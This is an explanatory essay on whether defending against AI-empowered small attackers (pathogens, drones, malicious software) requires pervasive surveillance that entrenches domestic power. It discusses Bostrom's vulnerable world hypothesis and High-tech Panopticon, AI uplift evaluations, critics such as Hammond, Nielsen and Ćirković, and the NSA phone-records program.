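# Whether AI-enabled defense against small attackers requires surveillance that concentrates domestic power

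## What defense against small attackers involves, and what would concentrate power

Defense against small attackers means protecting a population from "small actors", individuals or small groups without state backing who could kill many people or disable essential services. The debate most often concerns engineered pathogens, armed drones and malicious software. Nuclear weapons have stayed out of small actors' hands partly because of their cost. Kreps (2021), in *Democratizing Harm*, observes that only a wealthy and capable state could pay for them and find the scientists, and that states with the technology have strong reasons to keep it from others. AI software costs far less, some of it is free to copy and adapt, and companies and universities drive its development more than governments do.

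Some writers conclude that only pervasive monitoring of the population could keep a society safe from small attackers. The best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, an imagined system in which everyone wears a device that AI monitors continuously. Critics worry about the people who would run it, because officials who can see every preparation for an attack can also see people preparing a labor strike, a leak to a newspaper or an opposition campaign.

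### The necessity claim and the entrenchment claim

This dispute involves two separate claims. The necessity claim is that adequate defense against small attackers requires pervasive monitoring of people. The entrenchment claim is that such monitoring lets those who run it avoid being removed or corrected.

The claim that defense requires surveillance and the claim that surveillance concentrates power can each be true without the other. Pervasive monitoring might be the only adequate defense, yet judges, legislators and voters might still be able to shut it down. People would then lose a great deal of privacy but could still change their government. Alternatively, checks on DNA suppliers and better software might be enough, but a government could build the monitoring anyway, cite the attackers as its reason, and use the system to stay in office. Showing that the monitoring was unnecessary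 would take away that government's best excuse, but it wouldn't help the people living under it. If both claims are true, a society has to choose between exposure to attack and rulers it cannot remove.

The claims also need different evidence. Engineers, epidemiologists and police can assess what stops attacks and how often. Entrenchment depends on institutions, so the evidence about it is what the holders of a monitoring system did with it and whether anyone managed to stop them.

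The dispute matters to a larger argument about international order. If AI favors defense, a state can secure itself by hardening its own software, guarding its own airspace and protecting its own people from disease, without needing to dominate its neighbors. Several states could do this at once, producing a multipolar world, in which several states or blocs hold comparable power and none can dominate the rest. Such a balance limits what governments can do to one another, but not what each does at home. The United States and the Soviet Union balanced each other for four decades, and for nearly all of that time Soviet citizens could not vote their government out. Equality between states is therefore compatible with domestic concentration of power, meaning a shift of power inside a state toward a few people or bodies that courts, voters and rivals can no longer check. It may even help that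 concentration last, because outsiders can do little to reform a state they cannot threaten.

### The stages of an attack and the defenses that act on them

An attacker must gain knowledge, obtain materials, prepare the weapon and launch it, after which the harm spreads or stays contained. Four kinds of defense can act at different points in this process. Watching people means tracking what they say, buy, read or do to find those who intend harm. Chokepoint monitoring checks only the few places an attacker must pass, such as companies that make DNA to order. Environmental monitoring looks for the threat itself in air, wastewater or airspace, without identifying people. Passive protection, such as clean indoor air or repaired software, reduces the harm of an attack without detecting anyone.

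| Stage | Pathogen | Drone | Malicious software | Defenses that can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining knowledge | Learning laboratory methods | Learning to build and fly | Learning to find flaws in programs | Watching persons; chokepoint monitoring at AI services |
| Obtaining materials | Buying DNA, reagents and equipment | Buying parts and explosives | Renting servers or computing time | Watching persons; chokepoint monitoring at sellers |
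| Preparing | Laboratory work | Assembly and test flights | Writing and testing code | Watching persons; environmental monitoring of test flights |
| Launching | Release | Flight to the target | Break-in | Environmental monitoring; passive protection |
| Harm spreading | Infection passes between people | Damage mostly stays at the target | Code passes between machines | Environmental monitoring; passive protection |

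The claim that surveillance is necessary is strongest at the preparation stage. Someone who already owns the equipment and works alone in a rented room does not need a supplier and gives outdoor sensors nothing to detect, so only a system that watches the person would detect the work. Preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping a prohibited act before anyone carries it out, therefore has to succeed at the first two stages or monitor the room. Later defenses do not require identifying the attacker, but they have very little time to work against some weapons. A drone may reach its target minutes after takeoff, while an outbreak takes days or weeks to grow.

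Chokepoints work only if attackers cannot bypass them. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and report suspicious users. It can do neither with an open-weight model, because anyone can run the published parameters without the developer watching. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who have ties to the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, consider three responses to what they call extreme democratization: a modern form of civil defense with rapid countermeasures, safeguards on AI models, and stronger action against proliferation. They find none satisfactory. Safeguards break easily, open models are only slightly behind the leading ones, and no country controls what others release. Governments have also been reluctant to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never arrive.

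Most of that objection concerns the knowledge stage. An open-weight model can explain a procedure, but it cannot supply the reagents. Kreps also thinks that outright bans on AI would fail, and favors acting at a later stage, by having drone manufacturers install software that limits where their aircraft can fly. These limits require no record of the pilot, but they don't stop someone from building a drone from parts or reprogramming one.

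How much leakage a defense can tolerate depends on the other layers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a standard formula for the harm to expect from catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 100 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success causes 1,000 casualties, so the expected harm is 5,000 casualties a year. If police who watch everyone deter or arrest nine in ten would-be attackers before they try, the expected harm falls to 500. It also falls to 500 if supplier checks cut the success rate to 0.5 percent, or if passive protection cuts the casualties per successful attack to 100. Supplier checks and passive protection together reduce it to 50, provided that attacks that get past one are no more likely to get past the other. A defender of the necessity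 claim must therefore show that the harm remaining after all the alternatives are combined is more than a society can accept, and that watching people can remove it, not just that each alternative sometimes fails.

The formula makes the necessity claim look weaker than it is because it averages casualties over time. An average of 500 casualties a year could mean 500 every year or 50,000 once a century, and a society might be able to bear the first but not the second. The severity of an attack with a pathogen that spreads from person to person has no obvious limit, so pathogens support the argument for pervasive monitoring more than drones do.

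### What AI adds for small actors at present

Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning is likely to raise both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed, while physical obstacles still limit their severity. They do not estimate how large the change would be. One large experiment has tried to measure this for biology.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) along with the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants received no teaching or protocol and had to choose the right materials from an inventory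 that also listed irrelevant ones. Their tasks modeled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Hong and colleagues later designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

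The trial could have missed a real effect of AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for the most advanced systems. But the work was easier than a real attack would be, since participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. Five of the 76 untrained people in the internet group completed the core tasks without any AI once someone else had supplied the room and the materials, which suggests that the need to acquire materials protects the public at least as much as ignorance does.

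Newer AI models can supply more knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which the AI company published with its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, assesses the model against two thresholds. CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 is the ability to replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, though it concedes that this is hard to establish with full confidence, and judges that the model has not reached CB-2.

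On a test of practical virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks, above Anthropic's benchmark of 0.80. Specialists who tried to develop attack scenarios with it were less impressed. The biologists gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. Staff with general scientific training also tried to design a weapon with the model's help, but reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as dose figures. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught such mistakes, but others carried them forward, and an unskilled attacker would be the least able to catch them.

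Nobody in these exercises had to make a weapon, so the exercises don't show how much of the model's help would work in a laboratory. They also describe the model with its safeguards loosened or removed, whereas the version on general sale blocks many biology requests. In *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), outside reviewers agree that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but object that the finding may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic has disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk. CB-1 is the threshold that matters for small actors, and Anthropic has adopted a precaution at that threshold without claiming to have measured how many more people could succeed.

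The gap between a test and a real attack is narrower in cyber attacks, because the model can carry out the work itself. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, the institute had estimated that it doubled every 8 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by a little under three and the faster one by almost six. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. The 4.7-month figure applies to tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time within a fixed limit on text, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

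AISI calls its set of tasks narrow and leaves open whether the two models mark a new trend. Both models have completed a full simulated attack on a company's network, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defenses. The tests therefore don't measure the balance between attackers and defenders when both have AI. Defenders do have it. Anthropic, for example, sells a service that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for flaws and propose repairs.

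Drones have spread among small actors with little help from AI. Kreps cites a count of 440 armed drone attacks by nonstate groups up to March 2020, all but seven of them in the Middle East and North Africa. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and to 260 in the first half of 2023. They add that what has passed between conflict zones so far is human skill.

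Generous and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups threaten a nation's survival, though they said this might reflect only the current state of the technology. The results of 2026 give more reason for concern about software than about pathogens, but none shows a small actor whom only pervasive monitoring could have stopped. The claim that such monitoring is necessary is therefore still a forecast. It may prove correct, and defenses take years to build, so the lack of a case today does not settle the question.

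### Five questions for any defensive system

A database of phone records, a DNA company's order check and a radar that spots drones have little in common technically, but the same five questions can show how each bears on the two claims.

1. What does the system watch? A sensor that reports a virus in a city's sewage holds nothing about any resident, while a log of everyone's calls holds a great deal about all of them.
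2. Who holds the record? It may sit with one ministry, with many competing companies, or with nobody because the system keeps none.
3. Which attacks does it stop? The answer should come from cases or tests where possible, and should name the stage at which the system acts.
4. Which attacks does it miss? If another defense covers the gap without watching persons, the necessity claim loses ground. If none does, the claim gains.
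5. What else could its operators do with it, and who could stop them? The use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond the one that justified it goes by the name of function creep.

The entrenchment claim depends mostly on the second and fifth questions, and an answer that is reassuring on paper may not last. A court that can order a system shut down is a check only while its judges can learn what the system does and the operators obey them. If the operators can also watch judges, legislators and journalists, they can use the system to weaken the people who are supposed to correct them. A network of air filters can't be used this way, whoever owns it. Eric Drexler has proposed monitoring that no single authority controls, to try to prevent this kind of abuse.

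## Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon and the case for universal surveillance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, so if the urn holds a black one and research continues, someone will eventually draw it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far by luck rather than by wise policy.

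### Easy nuclear weapons and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's main example is a hypothetical world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

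Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government that believed him could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method independently. Even after confiscation, plenty of glass and batteries would have remained available. Nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities, and governments would have enforced their bans with paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

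The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which Bostrom thinks describes the present world, has three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a small actor to do something that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
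2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states pursue money, power or status, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

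Small actors matter in what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The harder the technology is to use, the more destructive each use must be to create this vulnerability. If building one small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

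Bostrom's other types depend less on small actors. In Type-2a, powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction, for instance because whoever strikes first wins. In Type-2b, many people each do slight damage that adds up, as with greenhouse gases. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk and devastates civilization by accident. Surveillance of individuals does little to prevent most of these. Bostrom suspects that such surveillance could worsen conflict between states, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

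### Why restriction, deterrence and changed motives fall short

Bostrom doubts that anyone could halt technological development altogether, and thinks that doing so would itself be a catastrophe. He favors "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could delay the danger, but it offers no lasting solution if the protective technology is much harder to develop than the weapon. Secrecy fails when other people rediscover the idea. Controlling materials works well only when the ingredients are rare. The threat of punishment does not deter people who accept capture or death.

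The remaining option is to change attackers' motives. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, though he offers no data for this rate. One in a million of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive is 8,300. If persuasion or better mental health care halved that number, 4,150 would remain, and a few hundred would be enough to devastate civilization if nuclear weapons were easy to make.

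He estimates that halving the group would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require for devastation, and he treats each factor of ten as roughly equally likely. A short calculation reproduces his estimate. If the required number could lie anywhere from one upward on that scale, the chance of devastation is proportional to the logarithm of the number of attackers, and halving 8,300 attackers lowers it by

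log 2 / log 8,300 ≈ 0.30 / 3.92 ≈ 8 percent

The same arithmetic applies to the police, though Bostrom does not make this point. A surveillance system that stopped nine in ten attackers would reduce the chance of devastation by only about a quarter. Stopping 99 in 100 would halve it, and stopping 999 in 1,000 would reduce it by about three-quarters. If a single pathogen release were enough to devastate civilization, and all 8,300 people tried independently, the system could let through no more than about one attempt in 12,000 for civilization to have an even chance of escaping devastation.

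Policing looks more effective under the formula from Kempkey and colleagues, but that formula fits weapons such as drones, whose harm adds up attack by attack. When a few successful attacks would be catastrophic, somewhat better surveillance adds little safety. Bostrom therefore calls for policing of "extremely high reliability", and his argument gives much less support to the partial systems that governments usually build.

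### The system and its price

The High-tech Panopticon is his picture of such policing. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that cover several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software detects suspicious activity, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can take over, as in most buildings and vehicles.

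In Bostrom's design, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, the system sends an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens and passes the full recording to the authorities only if at least ten of them vote to release it. A milder version would put tags only on people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of everything such a system could do.

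These protections restrain the officers more than the people who decide what counts as suspicious. Software that recognizes laboratory work from hand movements could also be adapted to recognize someone printing leaflets, without any new cameras. Encryption would not protect people either because, as Bostrom notes, the tags could capture what they type and what appears on their screens.

Cost is less of an obstacle to universal surveillance than one might expect. Bostrom writes that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, a hypothetical price that he does not break down. For 8.3 billion people, that comes to about $1.16 trillion a year. The share is below 1 percent whenever annual output per person exceeds $14,000. At market exchange rates, output per person is now only slightly above that level,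 so the share would be just under 1 percent. In 2019, output per person was a little over $11,000, and the share would have been about 1.2 percent. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output per person is roughly $25,000, and the share falls to between 0.5 and 0.6 percent.

Neither measure fits the whole system, because cameras and chips sell at world prices while officers earn local wages. The share of output needed would also vary widely around the average. In a country where output per person is $1,000, the tags would cost 14 percent of it. Bostrom argues that the system, if it worked as advertised, could still save money overall by nearly eliminating many forms of crime.

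Bostrom writes that a society might drift into total monitoring because each step is convenient, or start a crash program after an attack. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,300 plotters in the world, that would mean 830,000 innocent prisoners. Such errors are hard to avoid because the base rate, the share of real attackers among the people searched, is tiny.

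### What Bostrom claims and leaves open

Bostrom concludes that surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of dangers, and he counts this as one considerable reason in their favor. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis, which he regards as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not weigh this reason against other considerations, give an overall verdict, or recommend building the Panopticon. He also lists harms: better social control could protect despots from rebellion, a majority could force its views on everyone, and people who believe they are always on the record might stop saying anything unusual.

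Bostrom accepts that narrower measures give partial protection. For biology, he mentions background checks on laboratory staff, tracking of key materials and equipment, and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that buyers would not own the machines. He also supports outbreak monitoring and better air filters, and says it might be prudent to begin with such measures. But he objects that each covers only some scenarios, and that the next dangerous invention may come from an unguarded field.

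Bostrom therefore claims only that a society needs universal surveillance if it wants a general ability to survive Type-1 vulnerabilities, including ones nobody has foreseen. Much of this follows from his definition of a Type-1 vulnerability, which requires that devastation be extremely likely as long as policing, global governance and motives stay as they are. A pathogen that cheap vaccines or masks already made harmless would not qualify. If a technology does fit the definition and motives cannot change enough, stronger policing is almost the only way to prevent devastation. The remaining dispute is whether engineered pathogens, drones or malicious software fit the definition, which the thought experiment cannot settle.

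Bostrom's argument also supports only a narrow power, the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority condemns, such as destroying a city. It does not cover suppressing acts that only the government dislikes.

### Building the capacity in advance

Bostrom doubts that a society would have time to build the surveillance after a Type-1 vulnerability appeared. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Authorities might then need intense social control within hours or days, but a reliable system would take many years to build, and building political support would also take time. He therefore raises the possibility of building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused.

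Bostrom sees the danger in this and quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez. Sanchez argues that cameras in every home that worked only under a warrant might operate lawfully for years and still be hard to dismantle and too powerful a tool if the wrong people came to control them. Bostrom calls a standby system "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key.

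One of Bostrom's answers is structured transparency, meaning technical and institutional limits that let a party learn one agreed fact from data and nothing else. Several independent bodies would have to consent before the system operated. He sees no fundamental barrier to such a design but does not claim that anyone would achieve it in practice. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could reduce the danger of totalitarianism if the alternative was a careless one begun in a panic. Even if the danger rose, he thinks the added protection might be worth it.

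Whether it is worth it depends on a comparison that can be written in one line:

v × s × D > t × T

Here v is the probability that a Type-1 vulnerability appears with too little warning to build a system in response, s is the probability that the standby system would then prevent devastation, and D is the harm it would prevent. The added probability that someone uses the system to establish lasting tyranny is t, and T is the harm of that tyranny. Bostrom does not estimate any of the five quantities.

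The standby plan also undermines itself, because s and t tend to rise together. Stopping all but one attempt in 12,000 is difficult even for an experienced organization, and a system that has never run at full scale would have to do it in its first days. The operators could improve their chances with practice, but that requires watching real people, so the more they practice, the less the system is on standby.

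### Pressure on states that refuse

The surveillance would have to cover every country. If one malicious release could kill billions, Bostrom writes, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens, or some other almost perfectly reliable way to prevent such a release. He compares a state that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it governed well in every other respect, and says other states would have grounds for complaint. Effective global governance could compel that state to comply, and Bostrom observes that, as far as his hypothesis goes, a dominant superpower could too.

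This is a serious problem for the idea of a multipolar world in which each state secures itself and leaves the others alone. The pressure to interfere would depend on the weapon. Other states could let a country decide for itself whether to tolerate easily made drones, since these would mostly endanger its own people and near neighbors, but a country where anyone could release a pandemic would endanger everyone. Its neighbors might then demand surveillance there, and a government that wanted the system anyway could tell its citizens that foreigners had left it no choice. If comparably strong states could not force one another to adopt surveillance, attacks could still come from unmonitored countries, and each state's surveillance of its own people would protect them less than promised.

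### Private security and the narrow corridor

Samuel Hammond raises a related fear with a different argument in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay series on how AI could change political institutions. He takes from Thomas Hobbes the premise that the more harm individuals can do to one another, the more a society tends toward either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. Hammond expects AI to increase the harm individuals can do while making monitoring much cheaper. He cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that railroads and telegraphs helped the American federal bureaucracy grow between 1817 and 1905 by letting politicians monitor distant officials.

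However, cheap monitoring need not strengthen the government, because constitutional rights restrict the state more than they restrict companies. Hammond gives the example of an almost perfect lie detector. A defendant could refuse it under the Fifth Amendment, but an employer could secretly record a worker's face and analyze it, which would make the American law against compulsory lie-detector tests at work unenforceable. He therefore expects private actors to take over the most extreme monitoring and liberal governments to weaken relative to the rest of society. He warns that once governments recognize AI as a threat to their sovereignty, they will be tempted "to clamp down in a totalitarian ...".

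In a later essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond describes a future in which the American government barely adapts. He presents the timeline as informed speculation, useful for planning. In it, neighborhoods buy drones and link hundreds of doorbell cameras to facial recognition. By the 2040s, private cities scan cars for contraband, log passengers' identities, test wastewater for engineered pathogens, and disable drone swarms with electromagnetic pulses. Few people go outside without private security. States are divided into police states or monarchies, failed states, and open societies with capable digital governments, and strong states conquer failed neighbors.

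The economists Daron Acemoğlu and James Robinson call the space between these outcomes the narrow corridor. A free society stays in it while the state and society are each strong enough to check the other. The state becomes despotic if society is too weak, and a state that is too weak cannot protect its citizens. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, which is highly decentralized yet orderly, with Afghanistan, where a weak state allowed the Taliban to supply order. He hopes that governments will adopt AI in their own work, give up functions that AI makes obsolete and negotiate a new social contract.

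Hammond points out a risk of refusing surveillance that Bostrom leaves out. A government that cannot protect its people may lose them to someone who can, and the new protector may watch them more closely. Hammond counts competition and the right to leave as advantages of private security, but both checks weaken in his own scenario, because residents who dislike the local cameras can move only to another guarded city or to dangerous territory outside. Surveillance by a company can therefore entrench its owners too. However, the scenario does not show that stopping the attacks requires watching people. Two of the defenses in his imagined cities, wastewater tests and airspace scans, look for pathogens and drones.

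### How likely a black ball is

Centuries of invention have produced no black ball, so at most a very small share of inventions can be one. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains why this gives limited comfort. People making discoveries by chance see only a tiny fraction of what matter can do, but once they understand a phenomenon they can search for its dangerous forms directly. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands under a thin protective coating, where the inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could light a blaze that spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and uses the example only to show that a world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it.

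Nielsen calls such discoveries "recipes for ruin". He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under today's weak policing and governance. He implicitly held that view for most of his life and now doubts it. He concedes that nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns all possible future technologies. The strength of the case for surveillance therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

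Nuclear history, the source of the thought experiment, gives some support to the skeptics. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so the price of energy is not a barrier. He also recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who already had the plutonium compound. Small actors have lacked that material, which is hard to make and under international control. This chokepoint has stopped them without anyone watching the whole population. Bostrom replies that the existence of a chokepoint was good luck.

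In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look random. He proposes mapping possible technologies and their connections, like the technology trees in strategy games, so that researchers could identify the black balls in advance and avoid developing them. To the objection that this is too complex, he replies that experts have often declared feasible things impossible. A harder problem is that a good map of the dangers would also guide attackers. Bostrom notes in general terms that risk assessment can create such information hazards. Someone would also have to stop people from developing the dangerous technologies the map identified, so the question of enforcement remains.

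### Whether the watchers are a danger themselves

States have killed people in very large numbers, often their own citizens. A government with the Panopticon would have reasons to crush dissent, suppress inventions that might shift power away from it, and develop dangerous weapons of its own. Officials might not use the Panopticon to prevent catastrophes, since governments regularly use the powers they already have to serve narrow interests. On this view, universal surveillance could increase the total risk of catastrophe, which would be a reason to oppose it even for someone who cares only about that risk.

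Bostrom grants part of this in a note, where he imagines that mass killing has fewer drawbacks for rulers because AI police can suppress any revolt and robots can replace the workers. He adds that the technology might also weaken their motive, since they could hold power without killing and would have more wealth to share. This does little to ease the worry about entrenchment, because the rulers stay in power in both cases.

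A better defense is that intense surveillance might be necessary only for a limited period, until protective technology caught up. A society would then risk tyranny for some years rather than forever. This defense depends on a reliable way to end the program, but Bostrom offers no procedure for doing so, and if the entrenchment claim is right, no reliable one exists.

Ćirković also raises the possibility that surveillance would create attackers. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If surveillance and policing slowly become totalitarian, more people may join the apocalyptic residual, and the state will then see a need for still more surveillance. A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković does not measure the effect. On Bostrom's assumptions, the effect would also have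 to be large to matter much, because doubling the number of attackers from 8,300 raises the chance of devastation by only about 8 percent. It would matter more for drones and other weapons whose harm adds up with each attack. Ćirković offers his ideas as additions to Bostrom's framework and accepts that the Panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

Nielsen doubts that the Panopticon would be worthwhile, but he is struck by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. Apple, he writes, knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most of its targets. He suggests aiming for "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it protects existing liberties and still suppresses catastrophic risks. He sees much room for improvement because most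 surveillance systems have operated with little outside oversight, competition or division of work among people with different motives.

Nielsen bases his comparison on impression rather than a count of abuses, and the companies he names answer to courts and can lose customers. Their restraint may come more from those checks than from the technology. He also says surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which makes the competition he wants hard to arrange. His proposal remains a research goal, and he leaves the design to later work.

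### Whether protective technology could close the gap

Good vaccines, effective masks or stronger immune systems might end a Type-1 vulnerability to a pathogen without surveillance. This is plausible because, as Nielsen points out, whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on the surroundings as well as on the laws of physics. Whether a virus causes a pandemic, for example, depends partly on people's immune systems. Bostrom agrees that vulnerabilities can be closed, and includes protective technology among the ways to do it.

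Bostrom's supporters can answer that inventing a defense is much easier than deploying it everywhere in time. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people and an air filter has to keep running. Even if all technology advances faster, a weapon and its remedy may arrive together and the weapon may spread first. Markets also supply too little protection, since much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc proposal would speed up defensive technologies that do not centralize control, but Nielsen argues that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make the market deliver them.

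However, the Panopticon has the same deployment problem, because it too must reach everyone and keep running, including in countries that may not want it. If a world government or a group of states could raise $1.16 trillion a year for freedom tags, it could raise the same sum for vaccines, clean air and protective equipment. Bostrom never compares the two uses of the money. Comparing universal surveillance with protective technology at its present, much lower funding assumes part of the conclusion.

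## The US phone-records program and the problem of finding rare attackers

Like Bostrom's imaginary Panopticon, a real US program recorded something about almost everyone to find a few attackers. From 2001 to 2015, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, collected the records of most telephone calls in the country. These records revealed far less than a freedom tag would, but reviewers with access to classified files examined what the program achieved, which is rare for secret surveillance.

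### How the program worked

President George W. Bush authorized the collection without a court order in October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks. In May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to rule on government surveillance requests, began approving it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The judge issued a ten-page order but no opinion explaining why the law allowed the NSA to collect everyone's records. The court renewed its approval about every ninety days.

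The most detailed public account of the program is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan agency within the executive branch. Each day, phone companies sent the NSA their new call records. These gave the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA had to delete a record after five years unless it had turned up in a search.

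Analysts could not browse the records at will. Each search started from a "seed", usually a phone number, and one of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with terrorism. The search then returned every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with the second group (the third hop). If each person has 75 new contacts, the third hop alone reaches

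75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

In 2012, the NSA searched phone records starting from about 300 seeds, which were numbers it suspected of links to terrorism. Late that year, the court allowed it to run these searches automatically and keep the results in a separate database called the corporate store. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board estimated that, at 300 seeds a year, this database would contain records involving more than 120 million numbers. Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose without suspecting the person of terrorism, and the court's orders did not require a log of those searches.

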